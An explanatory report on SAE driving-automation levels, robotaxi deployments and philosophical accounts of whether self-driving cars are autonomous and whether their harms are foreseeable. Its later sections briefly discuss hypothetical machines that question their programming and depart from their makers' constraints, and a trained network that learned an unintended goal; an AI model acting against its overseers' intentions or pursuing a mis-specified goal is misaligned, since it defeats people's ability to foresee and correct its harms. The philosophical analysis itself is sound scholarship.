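# Degrees of Autonomy in Self-Driving Cars and Whether Engineers Can Foresee and Limit Their Harms

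## What self-driving cars do, and two meanings of "autonomous"

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do the driving for all or part of a trip. Sensors gather information about the road, computers work out where the car should go over the next few seconds, and motors turn the wheels and apply the brakes. Companies run thousands of these vehicles as taxis, and some carmakers sell private cars that drive themselves in narrower circumstances, such as motorway traffic jams.

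People commonly call self-driving cars autonomous, but philosophers usually reserve the word for beings that govern themselves. This second meaning raises the worry that engineers could not foresee what an autonomous car would do or limit its harms. Whether the worry is justified depends on what the cars do and which meaning of the word applies to them.

### The driving task and the six levels

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. It first issued J3016 in 2014, and the April 2021 edition is still the latest. ISO/SAE's technically equivalent *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is also the latest edition. ISO/SAE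 began work on a revision in August 2023 but had published no replacement by September 2026.

J3016 divides driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to travel, and by what route. Tactical effort is handling the car in traffic, which includes deciding when to overtake, how fast to go and whether to change lanes. Operational effort consists of the split-second corrections to steering and speed that an experienced driver makes without thinking. The dynamic driving task, as SAE International calls it, covers tactical and operational effort but not strategic effort, such as choosing a destination. It includes steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and classifying objects, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people on the road.

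The levels describe how a person and a system share this task.

| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system cannot go on | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
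| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who stays ready to drive | Limited conditions |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical human driver could reasonably drive |

Automatic emergency braking counts as Level 0, because it acts for a moment and then leaves the driving to the person. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead while the driver steers, is Level 1. A Level 2 system both steers and controls speed, but it cannot recognise some events, so the driver has to supervise it throughout. Many drivers first encounter automation at this level. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving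 system safety*, China's industry ministry reported in July 2026 that Level 2 systems had reached 70.5% of passenger vehicles.

The large change comes between Levels 2 and 3. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, also monitors the road. At Level 3 the person may look away but must respond when the system issues a request to intervene, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds afterwards. At Level 4 nobody in the car has to respond to anything, so the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep.

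Writers on policy and ethics usually apply "highly automated vehicle" to Levels 3 to 5, meaning any vehicle whose system performs the whole driving task at least some of the time. The term is easily confused with SAE's "high driving automation", which is Level 4 alone. SAE International prefers not to assign levels to vehicles at all, since one car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 parking. The level at any moment is that of the feature in use.

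A level records what the manufacturer designed a feature to do. J3016 acknowledges that no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level. A Level 3 user who falls asleep is still, by design, the person who should take over, and a Level 4 prototype with a test driver on board is still Level 4. A higher level means that the person has less to do, but it is a poor guide to how sophisticated the system is. Level 4 shuttles have run on enclosed courses at airports for decades, and a Level 3 system that copes with mixed traffic in bad weather is harder to build. The level also does not indicate whether the car has a will of its own.

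### Where the car may drive, and how it stops

The "limited conditions" in the table are called the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another example is a truck that carries parts by day from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along prescribed roads. Each feature has a single domain made up of many variables, and it works as designed only when all of them are within bounds. Technical limits usually determine the bounds, though a company may also set them for commercial reasons.

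At Levels 3 and 4, the system must not engage outside its domain and must detect when the car is about to leave it. Designing this takes judgement. For example, a system that needs lane markings may carry on when they fade for a short stretch, by using its map or following the car ahead, but it has to hand over or stop if they stay faded. Level 5 has no such domain, but even a Level 5 car could stop for a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road, which a human driver could not handle either.

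When a driving system cannot continue a trip, the car should reach a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition. At Level 3, a person may have to bring the car to that state. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to do so unaided, for instance by switching to backup power, pulling onto the shoulder, turning on the hazard lights and calling for help. If the driving system itself fails, the vehicle may still have a cruder function that stops it in its lane. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as reaching a minimal risk condition.

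Stopping a self-driving car can reduce harm, but it does not eliminate it. ABC Color's *China regulará los vehículos autónomos para garantizar que operen con seguridad* (2026) reports that more than a hundred robotaxis from Apollo Go, the service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped suddenly in Wuhan in March 2026 after a "system error". Passengers were stuck for a time and traffic was disrupted, but there were no crashes or injuries. The article does not make clear whether the cars reached a minimal risk condition in SAE's sense or simply stopped where they were. Either way, a stop that is sensible for one car has different effects when a hundred cars stop at once, and an analysis of single vehicles could miss that. Global Times reported that China's new mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, which takes effect in July 2027, includes rules on when a system must begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre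 and how it must carry it out.

### From sensors to steering

J3016 defines the task but leaves the software design open. A common design works in stages. Cameras record images, radar measures distance and relative speed, and many cars add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception software turns these signals into a description of the surroundings, such as a cyclist twelve metres ahead, a parked van and a red light. Prediction software estimates where each moving object may go in the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning software then picks a path and speed for the car that obey the traffic rules and leave room for the predicted movements, and a controller converts the plan into steering and braking commands. The cycle repeats many times a second.

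Suppose a child is standing between two parked cars. If perception detects the child and prediction gives a modest probability that the child will step into the road, planning can slow the car before the child moves. But if perception labels the child as a post, the later stages may set the wrong speed even if they work perfectly, because their input describes an object that is unlikely to move.

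In a modular system, separate programs do these jobs and pass results to one another in a format that engineers have specified. The engineers can test each program alone, and after a failure they can read the intermediate results to find where it began. But any information the format leaves out is lost. For example, a list of objects with their positions and speeds doesn't show that the child is looking at a ball on the far side of the road.

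The alternative is to train one model for the whole job, which engineers call end-to-end. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values. It takes in sensor data and puts out a path or driving commands, and training adjusts the values until the outputs resemble good driving in recordings or score well in simulation. Because training adjusts everything together, the network can learn to use cues that no engineer thought to list, perhaps including the child's gaze. But when the network makes a mistake, engineers may have no intermediate description to read unless the designers also trained it to produce one.

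In practice the two designs overlap. The perception program in a modular car is usually a neural network too, and a company can add hand-written checks to a single model, such as one that rejects any path through a solid object. This report uses "learned driving software" to mean software whose behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The term therefore covers the single model and large parts of many modular systems. In both, engineers choose the training data, the measure of success and the operational design domain, but they do not write out the detailed behaviour. Experiments can test how far this weakens their ability to foresee it.

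### What runs without a driver in late 2026

Robotaxis are the most visible driverless vehicles on public roads. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing it to 14 American cities with more than 4,000 vehicles, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). Tesla offers driverless rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to the same report. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported in late October that Waymo had extended its service area in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within a single week. These are Level 4 services, and extending their service areas widens the geographical part of their operational design domain without changing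 their level. These figures don't measure how often the cars crash.

Private cars are less automated. Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* credits Honda with the first sale of a Level 3 car, in 2021, followed by Mercedes-Benz in 2023, and lists no Level 5 system as of early 2026. A Level 3 car still needs a person ready to take over. In heavy trucks, the developer PlusAI aims to deploy factory-built Level 4 vehicles commercially in 2027. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that PlusAI rates its safety case as 93.4% ready. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Because PlusAI is measuring its own progress, the figure is weak evidence of when the trucks will run.

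Driverless vehicles still get help from remote assistants, people in an office who can advise a car when it meets something it cannot manage. In one of J3016's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car still does all the driving. If the assistant steered and braked, that would be remote driving, which SAE International does not count as automation. Remote assistance is common enough that AVSC (2026), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, has issued guidance on how to train assistants.

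### SAE's case against the word "autonomous"

J3016 lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term for several reasons. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence had long used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Casual use then broadened it to cover everything a system does, making it a synonym for "automated". People also use the word inconsistently. Some apply it only to Level 5 and others to every level, while some American state laws apply it to roughly Level 3 and above.

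Another objection is that some self-driving cars depend on outside help. SAE International describes a vehicle that relies on communication with outside parties for important functions as "cooperative rather than autonomous". That description plausibly fits a robotaxi that needs a remote assistant to get past roadworks, so the objection applies to some of the most advanced vehicles in service.

The last objection bears most directly on philosophy. In law, autonomy means the capacity for self-governance, and the objection is that even the most advanced driving systems lack it because they "operate based on algorithms and otherwise obey the commands of users". An interviewee named Nicols later made a similar point from the engineering side in the SAE magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), warning that "autonomous" suggests a car with its own decision-making process, almost a form of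 self-governance.

The point about commands is strong for present cars. A passenger or dispatcher chooses the destination, and where a fleet's software selects routes or even destinations, it does so for purposes that people have defined. The point about algorithms is weaker as it stands. J3016 gives no argument for its claim that a system running on algorithms cannot govern itself, and some philosophers would reply that self-government depends on how the process works, whatever it runs on.

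### Two senses, and the claim at issue

Both uses of the word are legitimate so long as nobody slides from one to the other.

**Autonomy in the loose sense** means operating without moment-to-moment human control. It comes in degrees, so a car that can drive for an hour without help has more of it than one that can drive for a minute.

**Autonomy in the strict sense** means governing oneself by setting one's own goals and acting on one's own reasons, with something like free will. A machine could operate without human control for its whole lifetime and still lack this autonomy if all its goals came from people.

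A robotaxi has a good deal of autonomy in the loose sense. SAE's levels correspond to this only roughly, because an airport shuttle on an enclosed course and a taxi in city traffic can both be Level 4.

A foreseeable harm is harm of a kind that a competent engineer could have anticipated with reasonable effort, even if not its time and place. For example, any competent engineer knows that children run out from behind parked vans, even though no one can predict which child or which van. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable also depends on how specifically its kind is described. Every crash is foreseeable if the description is just "a collision", and none is if the description includes the colour of the van. For design purposes, the description should be specific enough for an engineer to act on. "A pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle" meets this standard because it gives engineers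 a reason to make the car slow down beside parked vehicles.

The incompatibility claim is that engineers cannot foresee and limit the harms of a system that is autonomous in the strict sense, meaning that it governs itself. As worded, the claim does not apply to a car that merely runs without a driver. Applying it to the robotaxis now in service would first require showing that these cars govern themselves.

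## What strict autonomy would require of a machine

Most philosophical accounts of self-government go back to Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he defined autonomy as the "property of the will by which it is a law to itself", and by law he meant moral law. Kant held that whenever a person acts on purpose, she acts on some rule of her own, which he called a maxim. Her will is autonomous when she adopts the maxim because it could serve as a law for every rational being. If fear, appetite or somebody's order determines what she does, her will is heteronomous, meaning that its law comes from elsewhere.

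Suppose two drivers stop for a pedestrian at a crossing. One fears a fine, and the other thinks that anyone in her place ought to stop. On Kant's view only the second acts autonomously, although their driving looks the same. So a car's driving, whether good, bad or surprising, is no evidence that the car governs itself.

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant also wrote about a machine that runs by itself, the turnspit, which keeps roasting meat turning once somebody has wound it up. Chiodo (2021) recounts in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)* that Kant distinguished an automaton driven by matter from one driven by representations, and argued that a mind of the second kind would still have only "the freedom of a turnspit". A robotaxi steers by an internal description of the street, so representations guide its movements, but on Kant's argument this would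 not make it free.

Kant tied autonomy to values that reason prescribes to everyone. Many later philosophers relaxed this standard, and Chiodo lists Gerald Dworkin and Harry Frankfurt among those who no longer required such values but kept the idea that a person determines her own course. Strict autonomy is closer to this later idea. It does not require ends that would hold for everyone, so a thoroughly selfish machine could in principle have it. A self-governing being also does not have to invent its values from nothing. Gransche, in *Normgiving Technology?* (2024), points out that people find most of their rules in the society around them. They are autonomous because they can acknowledge some of these as binding and reject others.

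The bioethicist John Harris (2018) was wary of calling cars autonomous. In *Who Owns My Autonomous Vehicle?*, he calls them "would-be" autonomous vehicles and uses an account of autonomy that he describes as consistent with the standard ones. He also raises the possibility that such machines "might develop ideas above their station", which would require them to have aims of their own.

According to Gransche, a person who makes a real decision picks one option over others that she wants less, on grounds that justify the choice, and this depends on her having a will. Machines, in his view, only select among given options by given criteria.

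To change lanes, a self-driving car's planning software generates several possible paths, scores each and carries out the best one. Engineers determined what counts as a candidate path and what lowers its score, so the process only resembles weighing alternatives. Gransche observes that a person never runs out of options, since she can always sit down or hold her breath, and that calling something an alternative already involves a judgement about what matters. A driver stuck behind a bus makes that judgement when she ignores the option of abandoning her car because she wants to get home, whereas the option is missing from the software's candidates only because nobody put it there.

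This standard is easy to apply to today's cars, which few people would say have a will. It would be harder to apply to a more capable machine, because people have not agreed on a test for whether a machine has a will.

In *Autonomy*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, Wheeler separates two kinds of machine autonomy. The demanding kind belongs to an agent that arrives at its own plan of life and revises it in the light of experience, which is what people imagine when they fear a superintelligent machine with hostile goals. The milder kind requires only that people have handed over significant control within some domain. Wheeler puts self-driving cars in the milder class, but he argues that even these must reliably sort the world into the categories that matter to people, such as pedestrian and lamp post. To reach the demanding kind, a car would need aims that outlast the current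 trip and some way of reconsidering them.

### How a word for people passed to machines

In ancient Greece, autonomy was the right of a state to make its own laws, free of foreign rule and of tyranny at home. Gransche credits Kant with the decisive step of applying the word to persons. Engineers' later use of it for machines was a second metaphor. Gransche doesn't think anyone can undo this change by insisting on the correct meaning, because defenders of an older meaning could make the same complaint against Kant.

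"Autonomy" joins the Greek words for self and law, while "automation" comes from a family of words for acting by oneself in an offhand, unplanned or chance way. Chiodo argues that people increasingly describe machines as autonomous and increasingly let automatic procedures replace their own judgement. She finds the second change more troubling. She argues that autonomy carries the burden of blame, which people are glad to pass to a machine. Her main case is self-driving cars. She reads the promise of "allowing passengers to stay passengers" in Waymo's 2017 safety report as an offer to relieve people of responsibility.

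Her evidence for this motive is thin. Apart from the wording of company documents, it consists mainly of anecdotes, such as her long struggle to get Google to correct her university affiliation. People may want to stay passengers simply because they would like to read. The etymology is also a poor guide to today's machines. Engineers generally expect an automatic system to be the predictable one, and by Gransche's definition, anyone who knows the rules and the conditions can work out its output.

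The transfer causes confusion in technical writing. Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory wrote in 2002 that an automatic system does exactly as programmed, whereas "an autonomous system has free will". Gransche, who quotes the passage, suggests two readings, neither of which implies that an aircraft literally has free will. Clough may have used the term as a metaphor for software selecting among options, or he may have accidentally contrasted automatic machines with human beings.

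### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Most engineering definitions don't mention the will. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) defines an automated vehicle as one with at least one driving automation feature, which would include a car with adaptive cruise control, and grades the features much as the SAE levels do. Engineers have also worried about careless wording. Fernández Llorca's *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021), which aims to clarify the terminology, cites an article on "autonowashing", a term modelled on greenwashing. For unmanned vehicles in general, a working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defined autonomy in 2008 as a system's own ability to sense, plan and act towards goals that human operators or another system assign to it. By this definition, a vehicle can be more or less autonomous even though its goals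 come from outside.

Some writers on artificial intelligence draw the same boundary using the terms weak and strong autonomy. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, takes the distinction from the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig. A weakly autonomous system chooses how to pursue goals that others have given it, while a strongly autonomous one sets its own goals and values and can revise them. In Yamada's account, a system that can only perceive, remember, move and describe its own situation merely reacts. Weak autonomy also requires a function that evaluates what the system perceives and remembers in order to select an action. Strong autonomy requires another function that rebuilds the others, including the standards of evaluation.

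Yamada considers whether reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually learns to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward, could supply this last function. He concludes that standard versions fall short because designers write the reward function and so determine what counts as good. His design is theoretical, and he judges autonomy by outward behaviour without asking whether the system is conscious. A critic could therefore reply that even a machine with all the functions might lack a will of its own.

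Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, gives the most useful account of the degrees. She analyses machine autonomy as independence from human control and measures it along three dimensions:

- **Independence from intervention:** how much of the task the machine carries out without a person stepping in.
- **Independence from oversight:** how far the machine runs without a person watching it.
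- **Independence from explicit instruction:** how far engineers let the machine infer its behaviour from data instead of writing out the steps.

A car can have a high autonomy score on one dimension and a low score on another. If it does all the driving while a technician watches constantly, it scores high on intervention but low on oversight. Porter plots an imaginary self-driving car with its owner on board. It scores high on intervention because it does all the driving, and moderate on oversight because the owner pays little attention but is present and aware of the surroundings. Its learned driving software puts it fairly high on instruction, though it would score higher if it kept learning after release. Most systems in use when Porter wrote did not, because their developers froze the software before deployment.

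A robotaxi with an empty front seat would rate about the same. Nobody on board can take over, but the company can monitor the car and remote assistants can advise it, so it is less independent of oversight than it appears.

Porter's first two dimensions concern the user or operator, and the third concerns the engineers. The third bears most directly on foresight, because engineers who have not written out the steps have less information for predicting the result. All three dimensions measure the absence of something. Porter borrows Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative freedom, which is freedom from interference, and positive freedom, which is the freedom to direct one's own life. She argues that people can have both kinds of autonomy, but present machines have only the negative kind.

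### Nyholm's scale of agency

An agent, in the plainest sense, is something that acts. If a car acts, it may seem to act independently, and many writers on self-driving cars have moved from one to the other without much argument. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, tries to separate the two by asking what functions a car can perform. He builds a scale, each step of which holds within some limited domain:

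| Form of agency | What it requires | Does a self-driving car have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursuing a goal in a way that responds to a representation of the surroundings | Yes: it travels to a destination using its sensors and internal model |
| Principled | Doing so within rules that forbid some ways of reaching the goal | Yes: it follows traffic rules |
| Supervised and deferential | Doing so under an authority that can stop it or take control | Yes: a person in the car or the engineers behind it have this power |
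| Responsible | Understanding criticism, and defending or changing one's conduct in response | No: it cannot discuss its reasons |

Nyholm compares the car to a small child, who can pursue goals and follow a parent's rules but cannot yet argue about them. If the child plays with toys under a parent's supervision, Nyholm counts this as the child's individual agency, because the child started the game for its own purposes. If the parent tells the child to rake leaves and then checks the raking, the goal is the parent's, and the two are acting together even if the child does most of the work. A self-driving car is always like the child raking leaves, because it never picks its own primary travel goals, and designers and lawmakers set its safety goals. Nyholm concludes that the car's agency is fairly sophisticated but belongs to a collaboration in which people are in charge.

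Nyholm's claim about supervision is easier to accept for cars with an attentive driver than for cars without one. He published in 2017, when most such vehicles carried a person with access to the controls. For cars without an attentive driver, he relies on engineers who monitor performance and update the software. An update changes how the car will behave later, but it cannot stop the car from hitting someone today. The engineers are like a parent who reviews a recording of the raking in the evening. They have real authority over how the car generally drives but much less over any single manoeuvre. Nyholm's point about who sets the goals doesn't depend on the speed of supervision, so it applies equally to driverless taxis.

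### One robotaxi trip

Nyholm says that the traveller sets the end and the car company determines the means. For example, a woman might order a robotaxi to take her to a hospital across the city. On the way, the car changes lanes to pass a stopped van and slows for a man who looks about to step off the kerb.

| Part of the trip | Who sets the end | Who or what chooses the means |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The passenger, within the area that the company serves | Dispatch software assigns a car |
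| Route | The passenger wants to arrive; the company defines a good route, for example by time and permitted roads | Routing software compares the available routes |
| Lane change | Engineers, who want the car to make progress and keep safe distances | Planning software picks the gap, the path and the moment |
| Response to the pedestrian | Lawmakers and engineers, who require the car to avoid hitting people | Perception, prediction and planning software together determine when and how hard to brake |
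| Traffic rules | Lawmakers | Engineers build the rules into the system; software applies them to the scene |
| Training objective | Engineers, who choose what counts as good driving and which data to use | A training procedure, also chosen by engineers, adjusts the network's values |

Software performs many of the tasks in the right-hand column but does not appear in the middle one. Gransche describes this division using three kinds of autonomy. Normative autonomy is the freedom to choose or reject purposes, strategic autonomy is the freedom to choose a way of achieving them, and operational autonomy is the freedom to choose the particular means, such as the braking force. (His "strategic" is narrower than SAE's, which includes the choice of destination.) People can delegate the strategic and operational kinds to machines, but he holds that only normative autonomy is literally autonomy.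 To have it, he writes, a car would have to be able to announce that it does not want to go to Munich today and would rather rev its engine because the vibration is so pleasant.

A machine's refusal to do something would, on its own, be weak evidence of strict autonomy. A robotaxi may stop at a flooded street, but it does so because engineers excluded floods from its operational design domain.

The table alone doesn't settle the matter, because a table for a human taxi driver could look very similar. Her passenger chooses the destination, the legislature writes the traffic rules, and an instructor decided what counted as good driving. An app may even pick her route. Yet she governs herself if anyone does. Unlike the machine, she took the job for her own reasons, accepts or resents its rules, and could pull over and resign. Where a goal comes from therefore matters less than whether the agent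 can adopt it as its own or reject it.

Training can produce a system that pursues a goal nobody chose, which complicates the last row of the table. Wheeler repeats an unconfirmed story about a network that engineers trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. It learned to recognise clouds instead, because most of the enemy tanks in the training pictures stood under cloudy skies. If a driving network went wrong similarly, the correct entry in the middle column would be "nobody". This would be a serious failure for the engineers, but it would not be self-government, because the network would not have adopted the stray goal for a reason, just as it had not adopted the intended goal for a reason.

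### Does more independence add up to self-government?

The case for a continuum of autonomy starts from the idea that people are part of nature too. Wheeler treats self-government as control over oneself and, following Daniel Dennett, denies that this requires control over every force acting on the agent. A footballer who allows for the wind when taking a free kick controls the shot, though not the wind. If human beings are biological machines, some arrangement of mechanisms already produces full autonomy, and simpler arrangements may produce less of it.

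To define degrees of autonomy, Wheeler uses an analysis by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. She asked how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the agent rather than being designed from outside, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. A robotaxi partly meets the first criterion. Training has shaped its software, but every car running the same frozen version has the same history, so it lacks the individuality that Boden had in mind. On the second, nobody designed the internal organisation of its network, but it emerged from a procedure that engineers ran. The robotaxi barely meets the third, because engineers reflect on its mechanisms and change them.

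Wheeler thinks Boden's scheme leaves out the agent's own plan of life, and he asks whether mechanisms could supply that too. Having such a plan partly involves taking on new values with experience. He cites work by Niker, Reiner and Felsen, who propose that the brain does this by Bayesian inference, a rule for revising how strongly a belief is held when new evidence arrives. Programmers have used Bayesian methods for decades, so this part of the problem may be less mysterious than it sounds. Wheeler admits that harder questions remain, including what would make a plan the machine's own and whether a planner must be conscious.

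The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) argues that machines differ in kind from autonomous beings. It holds that autonomy requires self-legislation, moral responsibility and free will, and that machines have none of these because programming and external inputs determine what they do. It therefore prefers to call them "independent". The weak point is the inference that machines lack free will because their behavior is determined. Genes and upbringing also shape what people do, and if outside causes are enough to rule out autonomy, it is unclear why humans would count as autonomous.

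Gransche makes the argument more carefully. He grants that a machine may change its own criteria through learning, but only according to further criteria, which also come from outside. He anticipates the objection about genes and upbringing, and replies that the influences on a person conflict, so she can follow custom against appetite or break a rule she considers valid. This reply is not strong, because conflicting influences are still influences, and a robotaxi also has to reconcile the conflicting demands of making progress and being careful. Gransche has a stronger argument in a claim he takes from the philosopher Christoph Hubig, that a machine may represent its rules, and even itself as the holder of those rules, without being a subject who recognises or rejects them. This distinguishes the robotaxi from the taxi driver, who can recognise or reject the rules she follows.

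To separate the two positions, imagine that a robotaxi company collapses overnight and its staff walk out, leaving the cars switched on. With no remote assistants and nobody watching, the cars become more independent on Porter's first two dimensions. They go on answering ride requests until their batteries run down. Suppose they also keep learning from the road, which makes them more independent on the third dimension too. The learning still pushes them towards the objective that the departed engineers wrote. Deleting that objective would leave the cars with no goal rather than give them one of their own.

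Self-government can also exist with very little independence. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board wrote that "there are no fully autonomous systems just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers", which Nyholm quotes to show that supervision is normal. But a soldier under close orders can still judge that an order is wrong and refuse it, so she keeps all her autonomy in the strict sense even though she has little in the loose sense. The abandoned taxis have a lot of autonomy in the loose sense and none in the strict sense.

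More independence therefore does not add up to strict autonomy, but strict autonomy could still develop gradually in another way. Nyholm's small child will become a responsible adult, though no parent can name the day it happens. The child gets there by learning to understand and question reasons, which playing unsupervised for longer would not teach. Boden's third measure, the power to reflect on one's own mechanisms and change them, comes closest to this ability, and a machine might acquire it by degrees. Porter argues that neither logic nor physical law rules out future machines becoming moral agents, though she thinks today's machines fall short. Gransche calls the possibility speculative and sets it aside.

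If engineers ever built a strictly autonomous car, it would not obviously be more dangerous. Wheeler suggests, speculatively by his own account, that a machine able to reflect on how its actions affect sentient beings, and to revise its plans accordingly, might be less likely to harm them unknowingly. He adds that this would help only if its plan of life rested on an understanding of human beings and empathy for them. His suggestion runs against the incompatibility claim, according to which self-government would put a car's harms beyond its engineers' foresight and control.

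## The argument that strict autonomy defeats foresight

The incompatibility claim has no well-known statement in the literature on cars, and the closest versions concern weapons. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, distinguishes a weapon that acts without oversight but within its programming from a machine that has autonomy and can question the programming itself. He thinks such a machine's decisions would be unpredictable, and that its makers could not guarantee that it would agree with them without limiting its autonomy. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom to hold responsible when a robot commits a war crime. He writes that the possibility of a robot making choices its programmers did not predict "is inherent in the claim that it is autonomous". Harris, who does write about cars, asks instead whether people would be entitled to impose safety measures on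 a machine with autonomy.

Applied to a car, these remarks suggest the following argument. It is a reconstruction, and none of the three authors asserts all of it.

1. A strictly autonomous car would set its own ends and act on its own reasons.
2. Nobody can predict the choices of a being that does this.
3. Engineers who cannot predict a car's choices cannot foresee the harms it will cause.
4. Any constraint strong enough to limit those harms would either end the car's autonomy or wrong the car.
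5. Therefore engineers cannot foresee the harms of a strictly autonomous car, and cannot limit them while keeping it autonomous and treating it rightly.

Premise 1 only repeats the definition of strict autonomy, so the dispute is about the other three. The argument also uses "cannot" in three senses. When engineers cannot predict a choice, they lack knowledge. If constraint ends autonomy, they cannot constrain an autonomous car because a constrained autonomous car is a contradiction. If constraint wrongs the car, they are able to limit its harms but ought not to. A person could accept any one of these ideas and reject the other two.

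### Whether free will makes choices unpredictable

Philosophers disagree about whether free will could exist in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens next. Libertarians (the term is unrelated to politics here) say it could not. On their view, a driver who freely turned left could have turned right even if everything beforehand, including the state of her brain, had been exactly the same. Compatibilists think free will can exist in a deterministic world, and they count the left turn as free if it resulted in the right way from the driver's own deliberation, whatever physically caused that deliberation. The podcast Mindscape, introducing the compatibilist philosopher Christian List, explains that a person may have no freedom at the level of particles and still have it at the level of human agents.

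Libertarianism gives premise 2 its best support. If nothing settled the driver's choice beforehand, even an observer who knew the whole past could not have deduced it. But engineers do not need certainty. Physicists can predict very accurately what fraction of a large radium sample will decay in a year, even though they cannot predict when a particular atom will decay. Some libertarians also think undetermined choices are fairly unusual. Robert Kane, in *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), held that they occur mainly when a person is torn between options she has strong reasons to take. A careful driver who brakes for a child is seldom torn. On Kane's account, she can brake freely even if her character by then makes any other outcome impossible, because her earlier choices helped to form that character.

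Libertarianism also makes it hard to see how the claim could apply to a car. On this view, a computer that runs its program deterministically would have no free will. Adding random numbers would not give it any, since, as Sparrow says, randomness is no evidence of autonomy. Defending premise 2 requires a machine whose choices are undetermined but still its own, and nobody has a design for one.

Compatibilists think an action can be successfully predicted and still be free. Kant, though not a compatibilist of the usual kind, wrote in the *Critique of Practical Reason* that if we knew a man's mind and circumstances deeply enough, we could calculate his conduct as surely as an eclipse and still maintain that he was free. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) applies a similar idea to machines. He argues that we should ask whether the best explanation of a system's behaviour treats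 it as an agent with intentions, a choice between alternatives and control over its actions, rather than whether its algorithms are indeterministic or its behaviour is unpredictable.

Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that the philosopher Frank Martela found that two agents built on large language models met three conditions of this kind. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that such functional autonomy is free will only if the system is conscious. Neither position treats unpredictability as a mark of freedom. The three conditions also don't include setting one's own ends, so an agent could meet them without being strictly autonomous.

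One compatibilist theory even suggests that free agents should be easier to anticipate. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) summarises it as explaining the kind of autonomy that makes people responsible in terms of their sensitivity to reasons. The best-known version is in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They imagine changing a person's circumstances while keeping the way she makes decisions the same. She is responsible if she would recognise reasons to act differently, in a pattern that an observer could understand, and would act on at least some of them. The way she decides must also be her own, not implanted by a hypnotist, for example. Fischer and Ravizza offer this as an account of responsibility, and they think it holds even if determinism removes the power to do otherwise.

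A driver might slow down when one child is standing near the kerb, speed up for two and slow down again for three. She responds to children, but in no pattern that makes sense, and this counts against her being responsible. To pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, a driver has to respond in an intelligible way, so people who know what she cares about can anticipate much of what she will do.

### How well people predict one another

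Human beings are the only uncontroversial examples of strict autonomy, and they routinely predict one another. A pedestrian on a zebra crossing trusts a stranger to decide to stop. Harris quotes Martin Luther, who reportedly declared that he could do no other when he refused to retract his writings before the emperor Charles V in 1521. Anyone who knew Luther well might have predicted the refusal, but it would be strange to say that this made the decision any less his own.

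Sparrow does not deny any of this. He compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, and observes that sending a child assassin may be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height. The child will probably kill the right person but might not, and Sparrow attributes that possibility to the child's capacity for autonomous action. His point is that an autonomous agent *could* depart from a prediction, even if it hardly ever does. A friend who has kept every promise for thirty years could break the next one, but it is still sensible to lend her the car. Premise 2 looks obvious only if we treat "she could surprise us" as if it meant "we have no idea what she will do".

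Sparrow expects future weapons to become "somewhat unpredictable" in practice, because they will form and revise their own beliefs. This forecast about learning machines could turn out true or false regardless of which theory of free will is correct.

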